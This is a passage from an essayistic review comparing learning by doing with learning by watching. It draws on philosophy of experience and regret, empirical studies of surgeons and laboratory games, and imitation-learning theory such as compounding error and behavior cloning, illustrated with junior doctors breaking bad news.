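A better reply is that people can imagine a new experience fairly well by drawing on similar ones they have had. *Familiar transformative experiences* (Randell 2023) sets out Cath's version of this argument. When people imagine repeating an experience, they reconstruct it from memory and get parts of it wrong, yet Paul accepts that they know what it would be like. So if people can imagine a new experience just as accurately, she has no good reason to deny that they know what it would be like too. Cath makes an exception for radical cases, such as gaining a new sense.

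I would not put grief in that group. The nurse has been through a divorce, and she once waited all night to hear whether her brother had survived a car crash. She has also watched other people grieve up close for eleven years. Paul could answthat the nurse cannot check whether her picture of grief is right unless she has lost someone herself. But she can check part of it, because families correct her when she misjudges them.

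Randell also imagines an emergency doctor who has never been an emergency patient but often thinks about what it must be like. After an accident, he becomes one. Nothing about the experience surprises him, yet it leaves him with a deeper understanding of patients and a new appreciation of his colleagues. This invented case is not evidence about real doctors. But if it is believable, an experience can change someone who had already imagined its details correctly, and the change sounds much like the readiness that Aquinas described.

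People can also have an experience without learning much from it. Another of Randell's characters, Sally, has had several courses of therapy for depression, and none of them worked. She knows what therapy is like, but she learns how to manage her problems only when she tries again, with encouragement from new friends.

The John Templeton Foundation describes a project in which Paul and a colleague, Xie, survey expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether they feel they learned something profound that they could not have learned otherwise. However, people can feel this way without having learned anything profound. For the nurse, a more telling test would be whether grieving families could pick out, without being told, the nurses who had lost someone themselves.

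Undergoing an experience might not teach someone what it is like for others. Paul herself warns people considering having children that their friends can describe what it was like for themselves, but not what it will be like for anyone else. If that is true, a nurse whose mother has died would not learn from that loss what a father's death is like for a man who had not spoken to him in twenty years and is now relieved, and ashamed of being relieved. She might even assume that he feels as she did. Having known several hundred families may help her more with him than her own loss does.

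### The driver and his passenger

On Paul's view, it does not matter whether a person brought the experience about. Bernard Williams, however, described a feeling that depends on having caused what happened. In his essay "Moral Luck," which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, adds that the driver is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when the child darts out in front of him.

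Anyone who hears about the accident can regret that it happened. But the driver feels what Williams calls agent-regret, which people can feel only about their own past actions or actions they took part in. Even a passenger in the cab, who was just as close and saw the same thing, will feel differently because he wasn't the one driving.

In support of this, Williams notes that people rightly tell the driver it was not his fault, but would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too quickly. The driver may also want to make amends himself. Williams suggests testing for agent-regret with a case in which insurance that somebody else paid for has compensated the victim. If knowing this settles the driver's unease, he does not have agent-regret. Williams thinks it would be a kind of insanity never to have such feelings, because what people have done, including what they did not intend, is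 part of who they are.

It is hard to say what the driver learns, and Williams was not writing about how people learn. The driver was driving well, so he has no mistake to correct. Williams says that, in decisions that affect only the person who makes them, people who regret how they deliberated resolve to think better next time, while those who are satisfied with their deliberation find nothing to learn from a bad result. The driver is in a position similar to the second group's, yet his regret remains. Perhaps he will now slow down whenever he sees children near a road, but a driver who has never hit anyone can also slow down because he dreads doing so.

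The line between agents and bystanders is also less sharp than the example suggests. Williams allows that the passenger may come closer to the driver's feeling if he thinks he could have prevented the accident. The junior doctor who noticed that the patient's wife had stopped listening, and said nothing, may feel something similar. Ferguson (2024), in *Feeling Responsible*, argues that people with a social connection to whoever did the harm can feel another kind of regret. His example is Martha, a student who learns that her grandfather helped to build the atomic bomb. She is not to blame, but she is more than a spectator, and her discomfort may lead her to think about what she should do now. Ferguson agrees that agent-regret would not be fitting for her. Still, if she can feel answerable in this way, a junior doctor might feel answerable for what her team does before she has done much herself.

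The nurse can have agent-regret without having lost anyone. Suppose she turns a dying man onto his side to ease his back, and he dies as she does it. She did nothing wrong, and he would have died that night anyway. His daughter, sitting by the bed, has lost her father, but the nurse may go over that moment for weeks in a way that the daughter doesn't.

The commander has plenty of occasions for agent-regret. One of his orders, given carefully and on good information, sends shells into a farmhouse where a family is sheltering. He may or may not feel agent-regret about this. Wojtowicz, in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*, discusses people who know they did something but regret it only as they would regret anyone else's action. In one example, Maddie breaks a friend's vase through no fault of her own. She says it's a shame about the vase and is content once an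 insurance company pays for it. The commander might likewise approve a payment to the family's relatives and think no more about it.

He gave the order but feels no agent-regret, so having acted is not enough to produce it. Making him suffer consequences might not produce it either. If the army demoted him over the farmhouse, he might regret only the demotion.

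## What have studies of people found about learning by doing and by watching?

A heart surgeon whose patient dies has chosen what to do, dealt with what followed, learned the outcome and suffered some of the consequences. If people learn best from what they have done and suffered themselves, surgeons should learn a great deal from such deaths. Researchers have looked for evidence of this learning in the records of two American states and found different results.

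### Surgeons after a death

KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, studied a type of bypass operation done without stopping the heart. The technique was fairly new, so surgeons still had a lot to learn. The data covered every such operation in Massachusetts over ten years. After dropping incomplete records, the researchers had 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital, which happened about 3 percent of the time.

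For each operation, they counted how many of the surgeon's earlier patients had survived and how many had died, and did the same for the other surgeons at the hospital. They then estimated how each count related to the odds that the next patient would die, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the date, the hospital and lasting differences between surgeons. Each earlier survival among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 0.7 percent lower odds of death for the next patient, and each earlier death with about 19 percent higher odds. Each earlier death among colleagues' patients was associated with about 3.5 percent lower odds, while survivals among colleagues' patients had no detectable association with the odds.

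The estimate for colleagues' deaths is the least certain of these. If such deaths had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong in somewhat fewer than one study in ten, and researchers usually want fewer than one in twenty.

Surgeons did not get worse with practice overall. At a death rate of 3 percent, a surgeon has about 32 survivals for each death, and on these estimates the improvement associated with 32 survivals is slightly larger than the decline in performance associated with one death.

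KC and colleagues explain the pattern by how people assign blame. Psychologists have found that people tend to attribute their own successes to effort and ability and their own failures to circumstances, and do the reverse for others. In one experiment, people judged basketball players less capable when the players shot on a badly lit court. So a surgeon who loses a patient may decide that the patient was too ill to save, and change nothing, while a colleague may assume that she made a mistake and try to work out what it was.

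This is plausible, but nobody measured what the surgeons thought, and KC and colleagues say their design cannot identify the mechanism. The deaths could also be a symptom of some other problem. If a surgeon's hands begin to shake in his late fifties, more of his patients will die from then on, so earlier deaths will predict later ones even if he learns all he can from each. KC and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out changes of this kind, but they checked that surgeons with more deaths were not operating on visibly sicker patients. They also found that deaths at other hospitals did not predict a surgeon's results, which suggests that whatever surgeons gained from the deaths of colleagues' patients was local and did not just reflect the technique improving everywhere.

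No one recorded who had watched whom, either. A colleague might have been in the operating room or heard about the death at a meeting or over lunch. The study is therefore more about learning from other people's outcomes than about learning by watching them work.

Surgeons with many successes did seem to learn from their own patients' deaths. In the published estimates, a death predicts worse results until a surgeon has performed about 276 successful operations, and better results after that. This threshold is three times as many as the average surgeon in the study performed. KC and colleagues suggest that a good record makes a death less threatening, and that a surgeon who knows how the operation normally goes can more easily see what went wrong.

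### When more failures stop helping

Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures*, found that surgeons' results first improved as deaths among their own patients accumulated, then got worse past a certain number. An earlier version of the study, in Park's (2023) dissertation, covers 307 Californian surgeons who performed 177,574 bypass operations between 2003 and 2018 and lost 4,216 patients. In that version, the turning point came later for surgeons who had trained at a leading hospital, held a fellowship that certified their expertise, or spent most of their working time on patients. Park found no turning point for deaths among colleagues' patients, and surgeons seemed to go on learning from them.

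Park argues that every death brings new information, but repeated deaths wear down the will to use it. Some of the 25 surgeons and physicians the researchers interviewed described something like this. One said a few bad outcomes could be chances to learn, but after more of them the surgeon would feel unqualified. Another, whose patient had bled badly after an operation, admitted clinging to every explanation other than poor technique. But again there was no direct measure of motivation.

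Park suggests that earlier studies may have disagreed because their surgeons were at different points on the curve, with either very few deaths or too many. This doesn't fit the Massachusetts results very well. Those surgeons had fewer than three deaths each on average, compared with nearly fourteen each in California, so on Park's curve most of them should still have been improving. (They also lost patients in ordinary bypass operations, which KC and colleagues did not count, so they may have been further along than they appear.)

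The difference may come from the statistical methods. Park cites a warning by Bennett and Snyder (2017) that a model with running totals of both successes and failures can show significant effects where none exist. KC and colleagues used such a model. Park did not use one in the main analysis, and the results held when Park added the successes as a check. I therefore trust the Californian curve more than the claim that surgeons get worse with each death.

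The effect of a failure may also change over time. A surgeon could operate worse in the week after a patient's death but better a year later. *The effect of failure on performance over time* (Avgerinos, Gokpinar and Fragkos, 2020) found that recent failures harm heart surgeons' performance, though less in teams whose members know each other well. Park describes the same study as showing that surgeons improve later, once they have made sense of what happened.

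Heart surgery is an extreme case. Davis (2024), in *Study finds not all failures lead to learning*, reports that Lee and Park say failures probably hurt less in jobs where nobody dies. But people seem to avoid learning from much smaller failures too. In laboratory experiments, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) asked people questions with only two possible answers, so people could work out the right answer just as easily when told they were wrong as when told they were right. They remembered less after being told they were wrong. But they learned as much from seeing somebody else get the answers wrong as from seeing somebody else get them right.

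These studies disagree about learning from one's own failures, but the ones that also looked at other people's failures found that people do learn from those. When a senior doctor handles a conversation badly, a junior doctor who is watching may learn more from it than he does, because she has no need to defend what he said.

### Giving one's own results more weight

In *The tree of experience in the forest of information*, Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues (2008) found that people pay more attention to what happens to them than to what happens to others. We might not expect this if people are bad at learning from their own failures. In the first experiment, 72 students at Göteborg University in Sweden played a game in sessions of twelve. The computer split each session into three groups of four, and each player picked a number from 1 to 7. High numbers paid best, but only if everyone in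 the group picked one, because payoffs depended on the group's lowest number. After each of ten rounds, all the players saw all twelve choices, and the computer reshuffled the groups at random.

Because of the reshuffling, a low number in another group was as useful a warning as a low number in a player's own group. Yet players responded about twice as strongly to their own group as to others. The researchers estimated that a player who weighted everyone equally could have expected about 82 Swedish crowns, while players averaged 73.

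Perhaps the players just hadn't looked at the other groups. To test this, Simonsohn and colleagues ran two experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In the first, with 54 people at MIT, players who had cooperated did so again 86 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated too, and 64 percent of the time if the partner had defected. What the other pairs did had no significant effect, although players recalled it almost as accurately as their own partners' choices. In the second, players had to write down everyone's choices after each round, and the result was the same. (This does not show that they ignored the other pairs completely. Estimates from groups this small are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.)

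In these games, giving extra weight to one's own results was a bias, because the information about other people's results was equally good and in the same format. In the first game, the bias cost money. Outside the laboratory, it is often sensible to give one's own results more weight. The junior knows exactly what she said to one family, but has only a colleague's summary of what he said to another. Her own patients are also more like her next patients than those in a case report from another country are. People may have learned a rule that usually works and applied it in a game where it didn't. Simonsohn and colleagues instead think emotion is responsible and say they find it hard to imagine another plausible explanation, but they did not measure emotion.

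The rule can also fail outside the laboratory. Simonsohn and colleagues cite research on American workers who put their retirement savings into their employer's stock, and so risk losing their jobs and savings together. When the energy company Enron collapsed, its employees lost both, but workers at other firms barely changed their investments.

This is compatible with what researchers found about surgeons, because people can react strongly to an event without learning the right lesson from it. A surgeon may think about her own patient's death for months, and be more careful with everyone afterwards, and still not know which stitch caused it. The games also gave players little to feel guilty about, because they were learning what other people tend to do.

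### Pairing a watcher with a doer

A fair comparison lets the watcher see everything the doer sees, and some experiments have come close to this. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Schotter and Merlo (2003) in which some people made repeated attempts at a problem with one correct answer while others watched. Everyone then did a similar task for higher stakes, and the watchers did better. Schotter and Merlo speculated that the doers, who were earning money, thought about what they had earned, while the watchers thought more about what other choices would have earned.

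Doing may have an advantage over watching when learners can choose what to find out. Markant and Gureckis (2014) had people learn to sort shapes into two categories. Some chose which examples to see, and others saw the same examples without choosing them. Those who chose did better when the rule was simple, probably because each example answered a question they already had. With a more complicated rule, choosing gave little or no advantage.

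The best-known experiment of this kind used kittens. Held and Hein (1963) raised most of their ten pairs in darkness, except for three hours a day in a round enclosure with striped walls. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness. A bar connected it to a basket that carried the other kitten, so both saw much the same things. After about thirty hours on average, the kittens that walked put out their paws when someone lowered them toward a table and avoided what looked like a steep drop, while the kittens that rode did neither.

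Both kittens had seen the same stripes, but only the one that walked could connect changes in the view with its own steps. This suggests that seeing the same things as someone who acts may not be enough. But the kittens that rode recovered after two days of walking freely in a lit room, so they could quickly learn what they had missed. They may also have been paying less attention. Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that could not walk around, but had interesting moving objects to watch, also learned to avoid a drop.

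The kittens were learning to guide their bodies by sight. The junior has been walking and talking for over twenty years, so she can already do this. These experiments suggest that acting matters a great deal when the learner has to connect movements with sensations, but can be a distraction when the task is to find the best answer to a problem that somebody else is working on.

### Twenty viewings of an expert

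Watching can also mislead people about how much they have learned. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, report six experiments with 2,225 people. In the first, people watched a man pull a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes. Those who saw the clip twenty times rated their chance of success at 3.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.1 for those who saw it once. Spending the same extra time on written instructions did not significantly change people's confidence.

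In three further experiments, people also had to perform.

| Task | People | Predicted score after 1 and 20 viewings | Actual score after 1 and 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw, out of 100 | 193 | 34 and 44 | 27 and 21 |
| The moonwalk, rated from 1 to 10 | 100 | 3.2 and 4.5 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze with reversed controls, out of 100 | 270 | 56 and 68 | 48 and 49 |

None of the differences in actual score is statistically significant, though a small benefit could still exist. In the maze game, for example, the data are compatible with a gain of up to about seven points, but people's predictions rose by eleven.

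Kardas and O'Brien think that viewers see what the steps are but not how they feel. In their last experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum watched someone juggle bowling pins twenty times and then rated how much they had learned. Some then held the pins for a minute without juggling them, and their ratings fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Ratings did not fall significantly among people who read the pins' weight and measurements or wrote out how the juggler did it. A little contact with the task was enough to make people more modest, even though they had not tried to juggle and failed.

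This is a warning for the junior, who has spent three months watching an expert make hard conversations look manageable. But it doesn't show that she learned nothing from watching. Kardas and O'Brien tested only people's first attempt, right after they had repeatedly watched a clip of one successful performance. Of the three tasks, only the maze game came with step-by-step instructions, and viewers never saw a failed attempt or a second way to do the task. Everyone had watched at least once, so the experiments compare watching a lot with watching a little, and don't test either against practice. Kardas and O'Brien say that people who have watched a lot might learn faster once they start to practice.

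### Two familiar names

Two of the researchers in this section, Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely, were among the five co-authors of a 2012 paper on honesty that the journal retracted in 2021 because it contained fabricated data. Both deny fabricating any data. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues write in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that in 2023 Harvard put Gino on leave and asked for four papers to be retracted over concerns about data tampering, and that Gino sued the university. The study of Massachusetts surgeons, on which Gino was third author, was not one of those four papers.

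That study's description of its data does not say who obtained them, but the records cover a whole state, so other researchers with access to them could repeat the analysis. The study of games had Ariely as its fourth author and Uri Simonsohn as its first. Ariely worked at MIT, where the second experiment took place, and the paper does not say who ran the sessions. But the Swedish experiment, which used no data from MIT, also found that people gave extra weight to their own results. Simonsohn was later one of the researchers who published the evidence that data in the 2012 paper were fabricated.

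### Someone has to find out first

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers asked what happens when a whole population learns by watching. In a simple example, knowing the right way to find food adds 10 points, and working it out for oneself subtracts 3. Copying subtracts nothing, but in one generation out of ten the environment changes and all the old methods stop working.

People who work things out for themselves always end up with 7. The first copier does better, because nine times out of ten the person she copies has a method that still works, which gives her 9 on average. So copying spreads. But then copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose methods may date from before the last change. If *p* is the share of copiers, *u* the chance of a change and *q* the chance that a copier's method works, then

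*q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

because the person copied must have had a working method and the environment must not have changed since. With these numbers, *q* falls to 0.7 when about 74 percent of the population copies. Copiers then get 7 on average, like everyone else, and copying stops spreading. The population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied.

This is known as Rogers's paradox. It is a paradox because people copy each other all the time, and copying seems to have served them very well. The result depends on the assumption that copiers copy blindly. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) showed that a population does better if its members copy first and work things out for themselves only when the copied method fails. But they have to try the method themselves to find out whether it fails.

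Copying did very well in a computer tournament that Rendell and colleagues (2010) organized. Entrants submitted 104 strategies for a simulated world with a hundred possible actions, whose payoffs changed over time. In each round, an agent could try out an unfamiliar action, observe what another agent was doing, or use an action it already knew, and only the last of these earned a payoff. The winning strategy learned almost entirely by observing, even though observations could be wrong and sometimes revealed nothing new.

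It won because agents tended to use the best actions they knew, so an observer saw only actions that others had already selected, while an agent that experimented at random mostly found poor ones. Similarly, the junior doesn't have to watch the six openings that the senior tried and dropped in his twenties. This doesn't refute Rogers, since some agent had to discover each good action before others could copy it. The tournament also left out the difficulty that Kardas and O'Brien studied, because an agent could perform an action as soon as it had observed it.

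So a profession can't rely on watching alone, even if a particular learner can. If every doctor learned only from older doctors and never checked the results, doctors would still break bad news the way they did when families expected them to lie.

### From skill to moral judgment

For skill, the evidence suggests that people need practice to perform an unfamiliar movement well, but can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from other people's failures, sometimes more than from their own. It is harder to say whether the same is true of moral judgment, because all these studies had outcomes that were easy to score, such as whether a patient survived or where a dart landed. A conversation about a terminal illness has no outcome like that. Even a family's gratitude doesn't show that the doctor handled it well, because they may be grateful for being allowed to believe something false.

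The prisoner's dilemma comes closest to a moral choice, because players could betray someone who trusted them. But Simonsohn and colleagues measured whose behavior people responded to, not whether they responded well. A player who defects because her last partner defected has learned something about other people, but she may also have become a worse partner.

In experiments reported on a conference poster (Wald, 2020), people who had watched a successful performance twenty times were more critical of someone else's failed attempt than people who had watched it once. People were also harsher when they knew that the person who failed had watched it twenty times, though watching that often does not improve performance. Attempting the task themselves reduced this unfair criticism. Fairness to people who fail is part of good judgment, so acting may improve judgment even where it adds little to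 skill. But the tasks were ones like copying an expert's drawing, where someone who fails has done nothing wrong.

To study prudence, researchers could assign some junior doctors to lead difficult conversations with families and others to watch the same conversations, then tell both groups how each family fared. A few months later, all the doctors would lead conversations in which honesty and kindness seem to conflict. Experienced doctors and bereaved relatives would judge these conversations without knowing who had led and who had watched earlier. The judges would sometimes disagree about what made a conversation good, and the researchers would have to decide how to handle this before they could say which group had learned more.

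## How far do small errors grow when a learner has only watched?

The results of such a study would depend partly on whose conversations the watchers saw. Juniors who watch other juniors will see some clumsy openings and what the doctor does next. The junior who spent three months watching the senior saw no clumsy openings, so she has no example to follow when she opens with the scan result and the patient's daughter walks out.

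Engineers call this *distribution shift*, meaning that the situations a learner meets when it acts differ from the ones it saw in training. The junior's own first sentence caused the shift, since the hospital and the families were the same as when she was watching. If she handles the walkout badly, the next situation will be even less familiar, and she will be more likely to get that one wrong too. This is called *compounding error*. Researchers have worked out that under some assumptions a learner who has only watched can do about as well as one who practices with a teacher, while under others its errors can double at every step.

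### A driver who stays in the middle of the road

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes an early machine that faced this problem. ALVINN was a small neural network, a program that learns by adjusting numerical weights until its outputs match a set of examples. It received a coarse image of the road and picked a steering direction for a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained the first version, presented in 1988, on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. It then drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. The pictures showed the road from many positions and angles, so the network also learned to steer back to the middle.

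Generating the pictures took about six hours of computing, and busier roads would have been much harder to draw. By 1990 the network was learning from a human driver instead. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of steering back from the edge. It needs them because it will sometimes drift toward the edge when it drives by itself.

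He solved this by having software make 14 altered copies of each image, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. The software also calculated the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver was heading. After about five minutes of watching someone drive, the network could steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour, even on stretches of road it had not seen before.

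So the network learned to recover from straying without either it or the driver having to stray. This worked because Pomerleau could calculate how the view changes when a van moves sideways, and roughly how steering moves the van. Nobody can calculate in the same way what a daughter would have said if the doctor had begun differently.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analyzed how bad the problem can get. A driver's choices affect which situations come next, so a program that copies a driver can face a different mix of cases in use than in training. Engineers usually assumed the mix would be the same, as they did for other prediction tasks. That assumption can hold for a program that labels photographs, because its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph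 comes next. Ross and Bagnell showed that when choices do affect later cases, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the horizon, the number of consecutive decisions in the task.

A simple worst case shows where the square comes from. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the learner has a small chance ε of slipping at each step while it is in situations the expert would also have met. Once it slips, it enters situations that no demonstration covers and never returns. It loses 1 point on every step from then on, and none before the slip.

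The learner gets through *t* steps without slipping with probability (1 − ε)^*t*, so the chance that it has slipped by step *t* is 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*. Adding these chances up over all the steps gives

expected cost = sum of 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*, for *t* from 1 to *T*

The chance of slipping at least once in *t* steps is at most *t* times the chance of slipping at a single step, so each term is at most ε*t*. The sum is therefore at most ε × (1 + 2 + … + *T*), which equals ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

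If the learner slips once in a thousand steps and the task has 100 steps, it loses an average of about 4.9 steps, just under the limit of 5.05. If each slip affected only one step, the average would be 0.1.

| Steps in the task | Expected cost if each slip costs one step | Expected cost if the learner never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

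Doubling the length of a short task almost quadruples the number of steps ruined, because the learner has twice as many chances to slip and each slip ruins about twice as many steps. In very long tasks the growth slows, since the learner cannot ruin more steps than the task contains.

Results vary widely around the average. In a task of 100 steps, the learner makes no slip in about 90 percent of its attempts and loses about 51 steps on average in the rest. Someone who saw it succeed five times in a row could easily conclude that it had learned the task.

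The assumption that a learner never recovers is pessimistic. If it got back on course within three steps of each slip, the expected cost would be about 0.3. The junior can usually do something like this, because she knows how to apologize and start again. But a learner that has only copied may not know how to recover. A teacher can, among other things, show it how by correcting its attempts.

### When copying is enough

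Many researchers took this result as a reason to prefer methods in which the learner acts and the expert corrects it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* shows that simple copying can do much better than squared growth in errors suggests, if it is done in the right way.

In the older analysis, the learner loses a point whenever its choice differs from the expert's. With *logarithmic loss*, the learner instead gives a probability to every possible action, and its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and infinite if it was zero. Developers train language models to predict text with this loss.

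Added up over a whole demonstration, these penalties measure how probable the expert's entire run is under the learner's policy. This is useful because how much worse the learner does overall depends on whether a run contains any slip. Until the first slip, the learner and the expert are in the same situations. So if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, a slip is equally likely whether the expert acts and we check where the learner would have differed, or the learner acts on its own. A learner that has only watched can therefore keep the chance of a slip low by fitting the demonstrations well.

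Suppose the chance of any slip in a run is 5 percent. In a task of 100 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is then at most 5, even if a slip ruins the whole run. If a task of 200 steps has the same 5 percent chance, the limit is 10, so it doubles with the length of the task rather than quadrupling. The main result of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* is that, with logarithmic loss, the guaranteed limit on the chance of a slip can depend only on how many demonstrations the learner has and how many policies it has to choose among, so it need not rise as tasks get longer.

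This requires that one of the policies the learner could end up with does exactly what the expert does, and that the same policy governs every step. If the junior needs the same judgment in the first minute of a conversation as in the twentieth, everything she watches helps her with every minute. If each minute needed its own rule, a longer conversation would give her more rules to learn from the same number of demonstrations, and her total error could again grow with the square of the conversation's length.

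Under these assumptions, the paper also concludes that interactive methods can do no better "without further assumptions" about the policies. This means that no interactive method is guaranteed to beat copying on every problem of this kind, though practice with a teacher may still beat it on a particular problem. The proof constructs a tiny problem, with two situations, two actions and two possible policies for the expert, in which every method must lose an amount proportional to the horizon divided by the number of demonstrations. This holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do at every step and can easily recover from mistakes.

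In one of the paper's examples, the expert's first move is very hard to learn, but a bad first move is easy to repair. A learner who only watches has to master the first move, while one who acts and gets corrections can do it badly and learn the repair in a few attempts. The junior would be in this position if the senior chose his opening by a hundred small cues, but a sincere apology would rescue any clumsy opening. In another example, one situation would immediately reveal which policy the expert follows. The expert never enters that situation, but a learner who can explore does, and so finds out the policy.

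Experiments mostly fit the theory. When a simulated figure learned to walk by copying, and when a program copied an expert at an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert did not grow much as the tasks got longer. The gap did grow in a third task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, but longer strings also needed a more complicated expert, so there was more to learn. In all these tests, the learner had the same network design as the expert, so the researchers knew it could match the expert.

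Outside the laboratory, a learner often can't copy an expert exactly. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, point out that a robot may have different senses and a different body from the person it copies, so it is bound to make some mistakes. They argue that it has to interact with its environment to learn well. The junior has a similar problem. When the senior sits in silence for a minute, families take it as respect, but if she does the same, they may think she has forgotten what to say. She can't have the senior's effect on people just by copying him, so she needs a way to find out what works for her.

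### Two worlds that look the same

A chess player who copies an expert's move can match it exactly, but a driver who copies an expert's turn of the wheel will almost always be off by a little. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this difference matters a lot. The guarantees for logarithmic loss require a learner that can usually match the expert's actions exactly. Steering is continuous, so a learner can get ever closer to the expert's steering as it sees more demonstrations without ever matching it. Rounding the steering to a few fixed positions does not solve the problem, because the rounding error can grow too.

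Simchowitz and colleagues began with *stable* systems, in which the effects of any disturbance quickly die away, as when a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. The expert was also simple, in that it used no randomness and acted similarly in similar situations. They proved that even in some systems like this, a learner with a similarly simple policy can do exponentially worse when it acts than its error on the demonstrations would suggest. The factor in their bound grows by 5 percent at each step until the error reaches a ceiling, which makes it about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

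If the system may be unstable, so that disturbances can grow by themselves, the factor can double at every step. This second result covers every policy that a learner could form by watching, including policies that act at random or remember everything that has happened so far. (It does require that the system can vary in enough different directions.)

Neither result depends on how the learner uses the demonstrations. Knowing how good or bad every outcome is, as in offline reinforcement learning, does not help here, because the outcomes all come from situations that the expert reached. In many of the experiments with people, however, onlookers who knew the outcomes did much better than those who saw only actions.

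In the proof, the learner may be in either of two worlds, and the demonstrations look the same in both. Suppose *x* is a van's position relative to the middle of the road, and the driver does nothing. In one world, *x* becomes ρ*x* at the next step, where ρ is slightly more than 1, so the van drifts further out on the same side. In the other, *x* becomes −ρ*x*, so the van swings to the other side and ends up slightly further out. The expert starts in the middle and stays there, so *x* is always 0 and the demonstrations are identical.

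Now the learner drives, starting slightly off the middle. Near the middle, any smooth steering rule amounts to adding a multiple of the distance, *kx*. Each step then multiplies the van's distance by *k* + ρ in the first world and by *k* − ρ in the second. These numbers are 2ρ apart, which is more than 2, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and the error grows at every step in at least one world. If ρ is 1.1, for example, a learner that chooses *k* = −1.1 removes its error at once in the first world but more than doubles it at every step in the second.

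In this example, errors grow even if the learner does nothing. In the stable version, doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, but it would not copy the expert, who acts in the situations the demonstrations cover. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed the two worlds so that any simple policy that copies the expert in those situations will make errors grow in one of the worlds.

Something similar can happen in a conversation. The junior sees the patient's wife frown, so she explains more. The wife only wanted a moment to think, and frowns harder, so the junior explains even more. Each explanation makes things worse, when the wife would have been fine if the junior had stopped talking. In another family, a frown might mean they had not understood, and explaining more would be right. If the senior's openings never make anyone frown, the junior can't tell from watching him which kind of family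 this is.

The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the world responds to its actions. If it knew, it could rule out the policies that make errors grow. It could learn this without practicing the task. The junior has over twenty years of experience with people who frown, and she could also ask the senior about them.

A learner can sometimes work out which world it is in while it acts. In the van example, it could make one correction, compare the result with what it expected, and steer correctly from then on. It would then have learned from its own action, even if only one. The result for unstable systems also covers policies with a memory, so this doesn't always work.

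Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several methods on the stable system they had built for the proof. As training continued, ordinary behavior cloning got better at predicting the expert's actions in new demonstrations but worse at acting itself. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. The people who watched a performance twenty times similarly became more confident without becoming more skilled, although the program did improve at prediction.

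Small errors probably do much less harm in most tasks than in one that researchers designed to be hard. The simulated walking figure also has continuous actions, and copying worked about as well in its long tasks as in its short ones. The theorems show that watching an expert who stays on course cannot guarantee success, no matter how much the learner watches, but they don't show how often it fails.

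### Disturbing the expert

Varying the demonstrations helps because the trouble comes from demonstrations that all follow the same path. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert can recover from disturbances.

Skilled people do not produce this variety on their own, but others can make them produce it. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) studied a program that adds small random errors to an expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, so the learner sees how the expert gets back on course. They proved that this keeps the learner's errors from growing exponentially, even in systems that are unstable without the expert's control. On a simulated running animal,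 enough of this noise improved copying about as much as more elaborate methods in which the expert takes part repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, some of those methods did worse than the added noise.

A hospital could do the same with actors. A colleague would open the conversation with the scan result, the actor playing the daughter would walk out, and the senior would take over while the junior watched. The junior would see him recover from the colleague's mistake without any harm to a real family.

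This is evidence that a learner can get something people usually attribute to practice without choosing the act or bearing the consequences. The learner lacked a record of certain situations, and it did not matter who had caused them. But the added errors have to lead to the same situations as the learner's own errors would. Small random errors can do this for a robot, whose first mistakes are also small and leave it close to the expert's path. But the junior's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose she talks too fast when she is nervous, and then answers questions that nobody asked. No one would think to put the senior in that position unless they had seen the junior do it.

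### Committing to several actions at once

Robot engineers often use another remedy, called *action chunking*. The robot predicts a series of actions and carries out several of them before it looks again, often for half a second to a second. In a stable system, looking less often can help because much of the danger comes from an imperfect learner that keeps reacting to its own errors. If it stops reacting for a while, the system settles down by itself. Zhang and colleagues proved that in stable systems, long enough sequences keep errors from growing exponentially, without any change to the demonstrations. Many robots work in such systems, because a simpler controller keeps the arm steady while the learned policy sets only where the hand should go.

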